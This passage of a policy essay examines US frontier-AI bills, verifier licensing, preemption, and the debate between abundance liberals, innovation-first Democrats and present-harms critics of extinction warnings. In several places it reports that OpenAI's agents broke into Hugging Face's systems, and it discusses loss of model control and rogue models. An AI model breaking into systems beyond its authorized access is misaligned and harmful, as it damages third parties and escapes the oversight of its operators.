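The developer also chooses and pays its verifier. Credit rating agencies worked this way before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks could take their business to whichever agency gave the better grade. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, prefers licensed verifiers because Congress would otherwise have to write technical standards into a statute, where they would become outdated. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that developed the idea, expects rival verifiers to improve one another's methods,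 but they might instead compete to be lenient. As safeguards, the bill sets rules on verifiers' independence and requires revoking the license of any verifier whose approved models turn out to be unsafe. But it also protects licensed verifiers from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless they commit willful misconduct, which removes one reason for them to be strict.

Officials could raise the bill's thresholds but not lower them. If better methods let a company build an equally dangerous model with half the computation, the Commerce Department could not bring that model under the law.

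Finally, only the Secretary of Commerce could use the emergency power, and no other official, including the president, would have another legal way to halt a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. The Secretary will serve under Trump until January 2029, so the strongest tool in the bill might go unused for two years even if the bill became law immediately.

Supporters also criticized the bill. Americans for Responsible Innovation objected in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that whistleblowers had no way to report violations. The bill lets any member of the public report a safety incident confidentially, but an employee could not use that channel to report that the company was ignoring its framework before an incident occurred. The group also objected to the bill's override of state safeguards, the provision that has drawn the most opposition.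 Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia, a Democratic sponsor, called the bill "not perfect" in a press release from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). After the Hugging Face break-in, he sought to add rules on containing models, according to Kelley's *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (2026).

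In December Trahan said she was revising the bill. Verifiers would get "embedded access" to the largest companies, which suggests they would work inside the companies instead of requesting documents from outside. Developers would have to report near misses as well as critical incidents. The government could order specific fixes, or pause a model, when a developer failed to mitigate catastrophic risk adequately. That would remove the need to show that a catastrophe was imminent, which Fathom had asked for in July. It would also let officials act while a problem was still easy to fix. Trahan cited the threat of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, as one reason for the revision.

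According to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), the July bill had not yet reached a vote, and in September Obernolte was hoping for a committee hearing in November and a floor vote in December. Bills that have not passed expire when a Congress ends, so in January Trahan would have to reintroduce her version, this time in a House that her party controls.

### Government testing instead of private verifiers

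Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, introduced the AI Risk Evaluation Act in the fall of 2025 (Fortune, 2026). Their bill would require developers of the most advanced systems to join an evaluation program at the Department of Energy, which runs the national laboratories, and give its testers what they needed, including a model's weights. A company that released a system without taking part would pay at least $1 million a day.

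This avoids relying on a verifier that is paid by the company it checks. The department's laboratories also have long experience with nuclear weapons secrets, so they are a more natural place to test dangerous capabilities than a new private firm. But the bill only requires developers to take part in the program to release a model, and it sets no score that the model must reach. A company could get alarming results and still launch, although it would have to explain itself to a government that had seen them.

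Senator Mark Warner of Virginia proposed a milder version, the Secure AI Development Act, in July 2026. It would set up a framework for testing frontier models before release but leave safety incident reporting voluntary. Voluntary reporting is the weakness that safety-first Democrats complain of, since a company with an embarrassing incident has the most reason not to disclose it.

### Whether the companies' support shows that the laws are weak

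Critics of the state laws point out that the regulated companies seem to like them. OpenAI and Anthropic publicly supported Illinois's SB 315, according to the news aggregator Particle News. Sam Liccardo, a Democrat who represents much of Silicon Valley, told Saxena that large developers and safety advocates both supported disclosure and third-party audits. One would expect a company to resist a rule that made it do something burdensome that it did not already do.

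OpenAI's record gives the suspicion some support. It opposed SB 1047 and backed SB 315, but both bills included annual audits, so audits were probably not its main objection. Unlike SB 315, SB 1047 also had a duty to withhold dangerous models and much larger penalties. But OpenAI took these positions two years apart, on bills that differed in other ways, so they cannot settle the question. A company might also endorse a law because it wants its rivals bound or fears a stricter law.

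The text of the laws is better evidence than the companies' opinions, and the Hugging Face break-in is a useful test case. California's law was already in force, but it makes loss of control over a model reportable only if someone dies or suffers bodily injury, and nobody did. The law's other reporting grounds fit the case poorly, so OpenAI probably had no duty under it to report the break-in to the state. The FRONTIER Act has no injury requirement for loss of control, and would have required OpenAI to report within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it had lost control of a model. The critics are right about the incident reporting rules in California's law, and Trahan's bill would fix much of the problem.

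Safety-first Democrats answer that a weak law is a place to start. Subramanyam called the FRONTIER Act "only the first step," and by December Trahan was describing its safety and transparency requirements as "table stakes." Illinois gives them some support, since it copied California's law and then added audits. But in New York, California's weak law gave the governor a ready-made text to substitute for a stronger one. Whether a first law leads to stronger ones or holds them back seems to depend on who is governor when the next bill arrives.

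Stricter laws may also have to wait for better evaluation and audit methods. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), commenting on OpenAI's proposal for a federal framework, argued that severe-risk evaluations and third-party audits rely on methods that do not yet exist and will take years to build. Trahan's bill faces the same problem. Its verification duty starts a year after the Commerce Department licenses the first verifier with room for clients, so companies don't have to hire verifiers before any are available. But if no applicant can show that its methods are adequate, the duty never starts.

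### The burden on smaller firms

The opposite complaint, that these laws will crush small companies, is weaker against them than against SB 1047. The states' $500 million revenue threshold spares small companies. Representative Scott Franklin of Florida, a Republican sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, defended it for sparing "the startups and innovators driving America's AI ecosystem." A ten-person company that builds an app on someone else's model has no duties under any of the four.

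The federal bill covers some young companies that the state laws do not. A laboratory with $80 million in sales and $3 billion in spending over three years would count as large under the FRONTIER Act but fall far below the states' revenue threshold. Such a company can raise enough money to pay an auditor. Covering it makes sense if the aim is to prevent catastrophes, because a model's danger depends far more on what went into building it than on the company's sales.

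Start-ups have more to fear from the bottom tier because it has no money threshold. Any developer whose model passes 10^26 operations must publish the report and meet the reporting deadlines. More companies will cross that line as computing gets cheaper, unless the Commerce Department raises it. The department would have to review the threshold every two years.

Compliance costs also take a larger share of revenue from the smaller covered companies. A $2 million audit would equal 0.4 percent of revenue for a company that earns $500 million and 0.01 percent for one that earns $20 billion. The largest developers therefore have a mild commercial reason to welcome audits, which may help explain their support. But a cost of 0.4 percent of revenue is unlikely to decide whether a company survives.

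Trade groups also warned that SB 315 would harm open-source work. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders might also harm it, because an order against a model extends to modified copies. But the order binds only the original developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act together with them. A start-up that had independently downloaded the weights could apparently keep using them, as it could have under SB 1047's shutdown rule.

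## Innovation-first Democrats and abundance liberals

Innovation-first Democrats expect AI to bring construction work, tax revenue, medical discoveries and an advantage over China. They think a badly aimed law could deprive the country of some of these benefits without making anyone safer. Compliance costs for start-ups are a small part of their concern. Most of them want some rules. When Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, set up a commission on AI in December 2025, he spoke of "potentially life-changing breakthroughs in medicine" and added that Congress had to stop bad actors from exploiting the technology, according to a release from Rep. Zoe Lofgren's office, *Leader Jeffries Announces New House Democratic Commission on AI* (2025).

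### What they fear losing

Governors talk mostly about jobs. In October 2025 Gretchen Whitmer of Michigan celebrated a multibillion-dollar site for Stargate, OpenAI's data-center program, and predicted 2,500 union construction jobs, more than 450 permanent jobs on site and 1,500 more in the community, according to Axios. More than half of those jobs will end when construction does, but that matters less to workers such as electricians, who move from one site to the next and stay employed as long as the state keeps approving projects.

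A state that turns a project away may not stop it from being built either. When Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois paused tax breaks for new data centers in June 2026, the state's AFL-CIO and Climate Jobs Illinois, a labor group, replied that the investment would go to Indiana, Kentucky and Ohio, "states that sit on the same electrical grid" (Dougherty, *Gov. JB Pritzker suspends tax breaks for data centers, urges more discussion*, 2026). Illinois households would then compete with the new data centers for power and get none of the jobs. This argument assumes that tax breaks decide where companies build. Between 2020 and 2024, 27 data centers in Illinois saved more than $983 million, about $36 million each, but that total doesn't show how many would have come without the tax breaks.

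Governor Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania promised in September 2025 to "defeat China in the battle for AI supremacy." A more careful version of his argument is that if American developers slow down and Chinese ones don't, the dangerous model will still be built, by a company American law can't reach. This is a serious objection to a law that could delay a release for months, but a poor one to California's SB 53, because publishing a safety plan and reporting incidents do not slow a training run. Competition with China can also be a reason for more regulation. At the commission's launch, Representative Ted Lieu of California attacked the Trump administration for selling high-performance AI chips to China. Limits on those sales are a form of regulation that costs American companies money.

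The medical argument is that legislators will tend to underestimate the harm caused by delay, because nobody can identify the people who die from it. Suppose AI helps find a drug that would save 10,000 lives a year, and a new rule delays it by six months. About 5,000 people die who would have lived, but their families don't know that the rule was responsible, whereas the parents of a teenager harmed by a chatbot can testify before Congress.

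But frontier safety rules would rarely cause that kind of delay. Clinical trials take up most of a new drug's development time, so a few extra weeks of model testing would make little difference. AI's best-known scientific success so far, Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, is a specialized system that predicts the shapes of proteins. It needed far fewer than 10^26 computing operations, and none of the three state frontier laws would cover it.

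Democrats who worry about poorly targeted rules can point to Colorado. In May 2024 Governor Jared Polis, a Democrat and former internet entrepreneur, signed a broad law against discrimination by automated decision systems. In his signing statement he expressed reservations and asked legislators to revise the law before it took effect. The start date for Colorado's rules has since moved from February 2026 to January 2027, and a company that paid lawyers early to comply with the original text may have to pay them again. But this law dealt with present harms, so it is weak evidence about frontier rules.

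### Keeping Silicon Valley in the party

Consultants and advocates told Axios that some Democrats also fear losing more of the technology industry to the Republicans (*Inside Democrats' AI division*, 2026). The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, whose firm fought SB 1047, backed Trump in 2024. A party that loses investors and founders loses their donations and perhaps some of the technical advice it needs to write good rules. The fear looks weaker since Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026, although a midterm election against the president's party is a poor guide to a presidential race.

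Ron Conway, a longtime Silicon Valley investor and a backer of Leading the Future, started Project Blueprint in September 2026 to mend relations between the AI sector and the Democratic Party, according to Truthout's *Democrats Backed by Industry Super PACs Are Writing the Party's AI Plan*. He hired Jay Carney, who was President Obama's press secretary and later worked for Amazon.

The industry has had a lobbying group aimed at Democrats for longer than that. Adam Kovacevich, a former Google policy executive, founded the Chamber of Progress, which calls itself center-left and opposed SB 1047. Its funders are technology companies and have included Google, Amazon and Meta. It supports liberal causes and argues that heavy technology regulation would hurt consumers and workers. The group's funding does not make its arguments wrong, but because it does not depend on Democratic voters or activists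 for money, its existence is not evidence that many of them agree with it.

Think tanks such as Third Way and the Progressive Policy Institute also make an innovation-first case within the party. Senator Mark Warner of Virginia offers a mild legislative version. He and Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, proposed a commission on AI and work that would publish recommendations within 13 months of the bill becoming law, according to FedScoop's *Warner, Rounds float federal commission to guide AI policymaking*. Congress would then decide whether to impose any new duties on companies.

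Democrats can represent the AI industry's home without resisting safety law. Sam Liccardo, whose district covers much of Silicon Valley, told Saxena that his own priority was catastrophic risk.

### The House Democratic commission

Lieu, Josh Gottheimer of New Jersey and Valerie Foushee of North Carolina co-chair Jeffries's House Democratic Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy. Frank Pallone of New Jersey and Lofgren, who had led the congressional opposition to SB 1047, joined ex officio. The commission is a party body and cannot pass bills or subpoena witnesses. Jeffries asked it to build expertise during 2026 by working with the industry, other interested groups and the relevant committees. At the launch, Gottheimer talked about staying ahead of global competitors, while Foushee promised "clear, enforceable rules of the road" and mentioned privacy, civil rights and jobs.

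A month later, 12 groups wrote to Jeffries to object to his choices. In the letter, published by the Revolving Door Project (2026), which investigates corporate influence on government, they accused Lofgren of siding with Google against AI safety legislation and Lieu of repeating industry arguments about innovation. Foushee had reportedly helped write an industry-friendly "Innovation Agenda" for the New Democrat Coalition, a group of centrist House members. Gottheimer had once worked for Microsoft and had co-sponsored a bill to loosen rules on banks' use of AI. Sludge's *The Democrats' New AI Panel Is Led by Big Tech Allies* (2025) had reported that he owned up to tens of millions of dollars of stock in technology companies that were trying to block state AI laws.

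The most serious of these complaints is about Gottheimer's stock, because he could gain or lose money from the commission's advice. Lofgren's opposition to SB 1047 is weaker evidence of industry influence, because she published detailed reasons for it and some of them were sound.

The commission's later conduct only partly fits the letter. Many in the industry wanted state laws preempted, but the co-chairs rejected the Trahan-Obernolte draft, which would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years. However, their *House AI Commission Joint Statement on Proposed Discussion Draft on AI* (2026) did not mention preemption. Gottheimer had already said that House Democrats were open to it with suitable exceptions, and Lieu wanted a single federal standard.

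Lieu told Roll Call in *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) that the commission would give Jeffries its own framework by the end of the year. In July, Lieu co-sponsored a bill that would require AI companies to include a mechanism for shutting down models that go rogue. Even Truthout, in an article attacking the commission members' industry backing, reported this as a change from his earlier warnings about regulation. The letter's signatories may have misjudged him, or he may have changed his position as the public grew more worried and AI labs' own agents broke into other companies' systems.

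In March the four co-chairs of the Congressional Labor Caucus (2026) urged the commission to oppose preemption and to include union representatives in its meetings. In July the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights (2026), a coalition of more than 240 organizations, asked it to support mandatory bias testing. The commission's recommendations may still go to a different body. Jeffries, who is set to become speaker, declined in October to rule out a select panel on AI, and some incoming committee leaders have been lobbying against one to protect their committees' jurisdiction, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

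### What abundance liberalism implies

In *Abundance*, published in March 2025, the journalists Ezra Klein and Derek Thompson argue that places run by Democrats have made essential things scarce through their own choices. Since the 1970s, liberals have given residents, agencies and courts many ways to delay a project, including zoning, environmental review and lawsuits. Many of these rules answered real abuses, such as highways that governments drove through poor neighborhoods. Together, the rules have made it slow and expensive to build apartments, railways and the clean power plants that liberals want. California voters approved borrowing for a high-speed railway in 2008, for example, and no passenger has ridden it yet. Klein and Thompson want fewer obstacles, but they also want a government that can build and fund things competently.

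Supporting abundance doesn't require opposing AI safety law, though people often assume it does because a safety law is one more obstacle. *Abundance* sets out no program for frontier models, so that assumption has to rest on the book's reasoning about other things, which applies poorly to AI. If a city blocks an apartment building, people go without homes, and if it approves a bad one, the damage is local and usually repairable. A model that helps someone release a pathogen could cause damage that nobody can repair. Apartment buildings also face more obstacles. Neighbors, planning boards and courts may each be able to delay one, but under SB 53 no official has to approve a model's release.

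An abundance liberal would have more reason to object to an agency that had to approve every frontier model. Its officials would be more likely to face hearings for approving a dangerous model than for delaying a useful one by a year, so the agency would lean toward delay. The same person could support a well-staffed government testing laboratory, or CalCompute, the public computing cluster that Wiener put in both his bills.

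Wiener's record is good evidence against the common claim that supporting abundance conflicts with regulating AI. He is one of the country's leading pro-housing Democrats and has for years written bills limiting cities' power to block apartments. Less than two weeks after signing Wiener's AI safety bill, SB 53, Newsom signed his SB 79, which allows taller apartment buildings near major transit stops. Wiener apparently sees no conflict between making housing harder to block and requiring AI companies to publish safety plans.

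Klein worried about AI well before the book came out. In a March 2023 *New York Times* column, "This Changes Everything," he cited a survey in which the median AI expert gave a 10 percent chance that losing control of advanced AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad. He concluded that humanity had to adapt much faster or make an enforceable collective decision to slow AI down. A month later he proposed priorities for regulation, including model audits and legal liability for developers, both of which were in SB 1047.

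The two men show that someone can hold both views, but not that most abundance liberals do. There is some broader evidence in the $120 million fund for abundance and growth announced in 2025 by Open Philanthropy, a foundation long among the largest funders of AI safety work. A better test would be whether abundance-minded members of Congress vote differently from other Democrats on a frontier safety bill, but the FRONTIER Act has not reached a floor vote.

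Abundance liberals do clash with other Democrats over one AI issue, data centers. Klein has used the phrase "everything-bagel liberalism" for attaching so many worthy conditions to a project that it becomes too slow or expensive to finish. Many Democrats now want to attach such conditions to data centers. In the Axios article *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI*, former Chicago mayor Rahm Emanuel took a position closer to the book's. Asked about a pause, he said he wanted faster permits for energy projects and wanted the big technology companies to pay for upgrades to the energy system.

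### Governors change their line

Shapiro started close to Emanuel's position. In the summer of 2025 he announced two projects worth $20 billion for Amazon to build. In February 2026 he still wanted data centers and warned of control by "communist China," according to WHYY's *Pa. Gov. Josh Shapiro wants more data centers*. But he now offered faster permits and tax credits to companies that paid for their own power, hired locally, consulted residents and protected the environment. The standards were still voluntary in May, and in PhillyVoice's *Gov. Shapiro's plan ties sustainability, transparency to tax breaks* (2026), a Food & Water Watch official said they read "like a Big Tech wish list."

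On August 18 Shapiro signed an order that made most of the bargain mandatory. It took data centers out of the state's fast-track permit program, banned nondisclosure agreements and made local approval a condition of any state environmental permit. That gives towns the kind of veto that abundance liberals complain about in housing. In *Governor Shapiro's Remarks as Prepared for Delivery at the Signing Ceremony*, he called developers "greedy" and "predatory" and said those who refused his requirements would have "no pathway" to the approvals they needed.

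The order is milder than the speech. According to *Governor Shapiro Signs Executive Order* (2026), from the Pennsylvania governor's office, a developer who rejects the requirements can still apply, but the state will start its review later and the developer will lose a sales tax exemption. The new process applies only to new applications. Databases listed more than 100 proposed projects in the state, but 15 had applied for any state environmental permit and five had everything they needed for a first phase. Shapiro said that most of the proposals were speculative and many would never be built, so blocking them costs Pennsylvania little investment. The state's building trades council supports the requirements because responsible developers can still build.

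Shapiro credited his change of mind to residents, including those of Archbald, a borough of 7,500 people where developers had proposed 51 warehouse-sized buildings. He was also running for re-election against Stacy Garrity, a Republican who wanted a pause on data centers, and a survey had found that opposition in the state had risen 12 points in four months, according to WHYY's *Pennsylvania Gov. Shapiro signs wide-ranging executive order reining in data center development*. He would probably have signed the same order that month whether he was responding to residents or to polls.

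Pritzker supported data centers as early as 2019, his first year as governor, when he signed the tax breaks that he paused in 2026. In February 2026 he proposed a two-year halt to new tax breaks, and in June he paused them himself after a bill to make data centers supply their own renewable energy stalled. Dougherty reported that companies had asked ComEd, the utility that serves northern Illinois, to connect nearly 100 data centers. Together they would draw more than 30,000 megawatts, and ComEd's customers have never used more than 24,000 at once. Pritzker only stopped the state from signing new agreements, although Axios later wrote that he had revoked the tax breaks.

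Axios called both men's moves "stark reversals" and did not include Whitmer, whom term limits kept off the 2026 ballot. Neither reversal was about catastrophic risk. A company that met all of Shapiro's requirements could still train any model in the building. Pritzker did sign Illinois's audit law, a separate bill, a month after he paused the tax breaks.

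## Civil-rights and present-harms groups, and their distrust of extinction warnings

Present-harms groups want legislators to start with the damage that AI already does to identifiable people, such as a man arrested because facial-recognition software matched him to someone else's photograph. Several of the best-known researchers in this camp also distrust the people who warn that AI could wipe out humanity. The quarrel became public in the spring of 2023, almost a year before Wiener introduced SB 1047.

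### The open letters of 2023

On March 28, 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on catastrophic risk, published a letter asking AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk signed it. The letter's citations included a 2021 paper known as "Stochastic Parrots," by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. They argued that a language model is like a parrot because it strings likely words together without knowing what they mean.

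Three days later the four objected in a statement on the website of DAIR (2023), the research institute that Gebru founded. They agreed with some of the letter's proposals, such as watermarks on AI-generated media, but called its talk of "powerful digital minds" fearmongering and hype. They wrote that the letter ignored harms already under way, including the exploitation of workers, the theft of data, a flood of synthetic media and the concentration of power in a few companies. Mitchell said in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have." The four wanted a law that would make developers disclose their training data and the design of their models, and hold them accountable for what the models produce. SB 53 requires neither disclosure.

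In May, more than 350 researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement calling for reducing the risk of extinction from AI to be "a global priority" (Goudarzi, 2023). The signers included Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, whose companies were building the most capable models. Bender and Alex Hanna, a sociologist at DAIR, replied in *Scientific American* in August with "AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype." They argued that the real threat was wrongful arrests, surveillance, defamation and deepfake pornography.

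These critics and later writers on the left have made four independent complaints. They say that extinction talk draws attention away from present harms, that it advertises the companies' products, that it comes from a philosophy and donors they distrust, and that existing law would be enough if officials enforced it.

### Whether extinction talk distracts from present harms

Extinction warnings could plausibly distract legislators from present harms because legislators have little time. A Senate committee can hold only so many hearings, and a member who has voted for one AI bill may feel finished with the subject. Warning about extinction also lets a politician look serious about AI without requiring any employer or police department to change what it does this year. The AI Now Institute, in *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation*, argues that in policy fights such concerns have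 "often eclipsed" material harms and drawn attention away from enforcing existing laws.

The best experimental evidence suggests that extinction warnings do not distract people from AI's present harms. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. One group read five headlines, with opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity. Another read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, a third read about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in writing would not affect the results. Depending on the study, participants then rated how capable AI was of causing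 each kind of harm, how likely the harm was within ten years, and how large its impact would be.

The extinction headlines raised people's belief that AI could cause an existential catastrophe by about a quarter point on a five-point scale. Ratings of immediate harms also rose slightly on the same scale, by 0.18 points in February and 0.12 in June, although the June increase could easily be chance. If the headlines had distracted people from immediate harms, those ratings should have fallen.

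The May experiment came closest to supporting the critics. People who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. But Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses across the three studies, and three or four of those would be expected to pass the usual threshold of significance by chance even if the headlines had no effect. Once they corrected for this, the drop just missed the threshold, with a p-value of 0.051. There was no drop in the larger June experiment. Its participants also rated AI as more capable of causing immediate harms than of causing an existential catastrophe, and more likely to do so.

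These results are good evidence about how ordinary readers react, but much weaker evidence about Congress. A participant can rate both dangers nine out of ten, while a committee chair who spends a hearing day on one has one less day for the other. Reading five headlines is also unlike living through years of coverage. A later review, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), treats the experiments as evidence against the idea that individuals get distracted, but leaves open how extinction talk affects funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Supporters of safety work have sometimes claimed more. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, cited Hoes and declared that the distraction claim "simply is not true."

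In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) consider whether extinction warnings have distracted governments from present harms. They point out that Biden's executive order dealt with both kinds of danger, and that Newsom signed bills on deepfakes while vetoing SB 1047. They also cite evidence that AI ethics organizations continued to receive funding as worries about extinction spread. One of them works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter, but anyone can check the order and the bills. Nobody can know how much more governments would have done about present harms if extinction had never come up. Swoboda and colleagues concede that there are some trade-offs, since someone worried about extinction might think that cleaning biased training data does nothing to prevent it.

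Congress's record does not fit easily with the claim that extinction warnings distract lawmakers from AI's present harms. Janet Haven, who directs the research institute Data & Society, spoke at a 2023 Senate forum on "doomsday scenarios." In *Democrats Have A Mandate. They Can't Repeat Congress's Tech Governance Failures*, Haven (2026) recalls arguing there that governing AI's current harms would build the capacity to deal with a loss of control later. In 2024 Senator Chuck Schumer released a roadmap that advised committees to consider various concerns about AI, but it was not legislation and imposed no duties on the industry. Haven blames the industry's money and access for Congress's inaction. She points out that Congress also failed to pass a privacy law after the Cambridge Analytica scandal of 2018, in which a political firm obtained the data of up to 87 million Facebook users. Few people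 in Congress were talking about extinction in 2018, so warnings about it are unlikely to explain that failure.

The critics have a better example in state law. California's frontier law took effect in January 2026, while Colorado postponed its law on discrimination by automated systems until 2027. But Governor Polis had doubts about the Colorado law from the start, and his doubts did not depend on concern about extinction.

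Extinction warnings may also be too weak a message to distract many people from present harms. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) concluded from message testing that such warnings had not produced sustained mobilization, and that concern rose when people heard about more immediate harms such as lost jobs and damaged mental health. This supports the harms groups' strategy of emphasizing present harms, but weakens their complaint that extinction warnings draw attention away from them.

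### Whether the warnings are advertising

A company that says its product might end civilization is also telling investors that the product is extraordinarily powerful. Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026) quotes Bender calling such warnings "part of this pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power." The DAIR statement adds that people who imagine the machine as an agent with its own will may blame it and forget the company that built and sold it. Supporters of frontier bills can fully accept this point, because SB 53 and the laws that followed it put every duty on the developer.

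Advertising is a weaker explanation for why the extinction warnings exist. Swoboda and colleagues point out that companies with dangerous products usually play the danger down, as tobacco companies did, and that frightening legislators is a risky way to sell a product. They think ChatGPT's popularity explains the rush of investment better than the warnings do. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 partly so that he could criticize it freely, and he had no model to promote.

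The companies' lobbying is a better guide to their sincerity than their statements. The New Republic compared Anthropic's and OpenAI's proposals for regulation with the climate plans of oil companies, which kept lobbying against climate laws they disliked. The magazine acknowledged that the proposals differ in important ways and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, may believe his own warnings. AI Now notes that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told Congress that regulation was "essential" and 15 months later lobbied against a safety provision. That is a good reason to distrust Altman, but it also means that OpenAI opposed the legislators who wanted binding rules, so the critics cannot treat the two as a single campaign.

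Bender's word "unsubstantiated" has become harder to defend since she used it in May 2026. Two months later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, where Mitchell had worked as chief ethical scientist. The break-in does not show that a model could kill everyone, but it does show a serious capability that OpenAI did not make up for marketing.

### Longtermism and its donors

The DAIR statement called the letter's hypothetical risks "the focus of a dangerous ideology called longtermism." Longtermists hold that improving the far future is a leading moral priority, because far more people may live then than live now. If the future could contain a trillion people, cutting the chance of extinction by one in a million would be worth a million lives on average, and someone who reasoned this way could rank it above ending wrongful arrests. The critics fear that such comparisons will always favor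 future people over people alive today. They also noticed that a footnote in the pause letter listed eugenics as an example of something "potentially catastrophic," although it has a long record of actual harm.

The donors behind the extinction warnings made these groups more suspicious. The Musk Foundation gave the Future of Life Institute about $4.2 million in 2021 and was its largest listed donor, according to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*. Musk had co-founded OpenAI and left on bad terms, and a pause would have hurt OpenAI more than most. LPE Project's *The Real AI Threat Is the Bubble, Not the Apocalypse* similarly criticizes Bernie Sanders for meeting Eliezer Yudkowsky, a leading predictor of extinction whose think tank had taken money from Peter Thiel, a billionaire who supports Trump.

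Funding like this is a reason to check an argument carefully, but it doesn't make the argument wrong. Sanders has spent his career attacking billionaires, so Thiel's money probably didn't shape his opinions. The objection to longtermism also doesn't answer the main worry. If AI had even a 1 percent chance of killing everyone now alive, the expected toll would be about 80 million people, without counting anyone unborn. A critic would have to argue that the chance is far below 1 percent.

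Specialists do not divide neatly into the two camps either. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts which three kinds of AI harm between 2025 and 2030 worried them most. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, at 26.8 percent, followed by the centralization of power at 23.5 percent and disinformation at 22.1 percent. The second and third resemble complaints in the 2023 DAIR statement.

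### Whether existing law is enough

In September 2026 a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and members of Congress began calling for action. In *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, Wimbish and Dayen (2026) called the reaction "mass panic" and said it was the worst setting for making policy. They published the article in *The American Prospect*, a liberal magazine that often criticizes Democrats from the left, and asked in its subtitle why anyone should panic "when you could just use existing laws."

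Their suspicion is partly about money. OpenAI and Anthropic spend enormous sums, and a slowdown might suit them for reasons unrelated to safety. Amodei had just suggested that the biggest companies be allowed to coordinate on slowing down, and Wimbish and Dayen described early steps toward a joint standards body as the formation of a cartel. Antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to limit output, because such agreements raise prices and shut out newcomers. In October, Hanley and Rao's *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026) called the industry's request for an exemption "a ruse," but also proposed a way to structure safety talks in the meantime.

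The cartel objection is strong against a private agreement, whose members could decide among themselves how much safety work to do and whom to exclude. It is much weaker against a statute. If Congress requires every large developer to test before release, the companies need no antitrust exemption, because they are obeying a law rather than making a deal. Since antitrust law can stop a harmful slowdown but cannot bring about a beneficial one, the objection supports passing a new law.

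Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission under Biden, had made a more careful case in mid-September. Common Dreams' *AI Firms Can and Must Face Liability for 'Dangerous, Unvetted Products'* quotes her saying that "there's no AI exemption from laws already on the books." She argued that officials could already charge companies and their chief executives over dangerous or defective products, and that talk of new legal regimes should not distract from that. She is right that officials can investigate a break-in without waiting for the FRONTIER Act. Representative Ro Khanna, who had opposed SB 1047, said that anyone whose AI does illegal things should face liability or criminal sanctions.

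Using existing law depends on officials who want to use it, and Trump will choose the people who run the federal agencies until 2029. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a former adviser to the Federal Trade Commission, warns in the institute's *AI Could Disrupt the Election* that many agencies would need more funding for the work and that court challenges threaten their authority. The Center for American Progress' *Taking Further Agency Action on AI* says that nearly everyone agrees on using current law where possible, but that what this means in practice "remains murky."

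Timing is the larger difficulty with lawsuits. Section 230, a 1996 law, protects internet companies from most lawsuits over what their users post. Tech Policy Press' *Congress Should Pass AI Law to Reassure the Public* points out that courts have only recently begun to get around it by applying product-liability rules to social media designs that harm children. That took about 30 years, too late for a teenager who needed protection in 2010. Lawsuits would work even worse for a pandemic, where the damage would exceed anything a company could pay. Consumer protection laws also don't generally require a developer to test whether its model helps people make pathogens.

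Harms groups want current statutes enforced immediately, but most also want new laws. The DAIR statement asked for mandatory disclosure in 2023, and the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights has since asked for mandatory bias testing. Three days after the Wimbish and Dayen article, *The American Prospect* ran *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI* (Moran 2026), which called on Congress to rebuild the in-house technology office it lost in 1995.

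### The quarrel over whether AI works

Someone who thinks a language model only guesses the next word will find extinction warnings absurd. The journalist Dan Kagan-Kans attacked that view in *The left is missing out on AI*, published in Transformer in February 2026. He quoted nearly identical versions of it from *The Nation*, *The New Republic*, *n+1* and *The New York Review of Books*, and traced it to Bender. She argues that a system trained only on text cannot, even in principle, learn meaning, because nothing connects its words to things in the world. Kagan-Kans replied that predicting enormous amounts of text may force a system to build some internal picture of the world, and that newer models are also trained to work through problems step by step.

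Kagan-Kans thought writers contradicted themselves by saying both that AI can't do your job and that your boss will replace you with it. But the two claims are largely compatible, since a boss can overestimate what software can do and fire people anyway. His argument about capability is stronger. Whether a model understands anything is a philosophical question, but anyone can test whether it writes code that breaks into a server, and the damage doesn't depend on whether the model understood the code.

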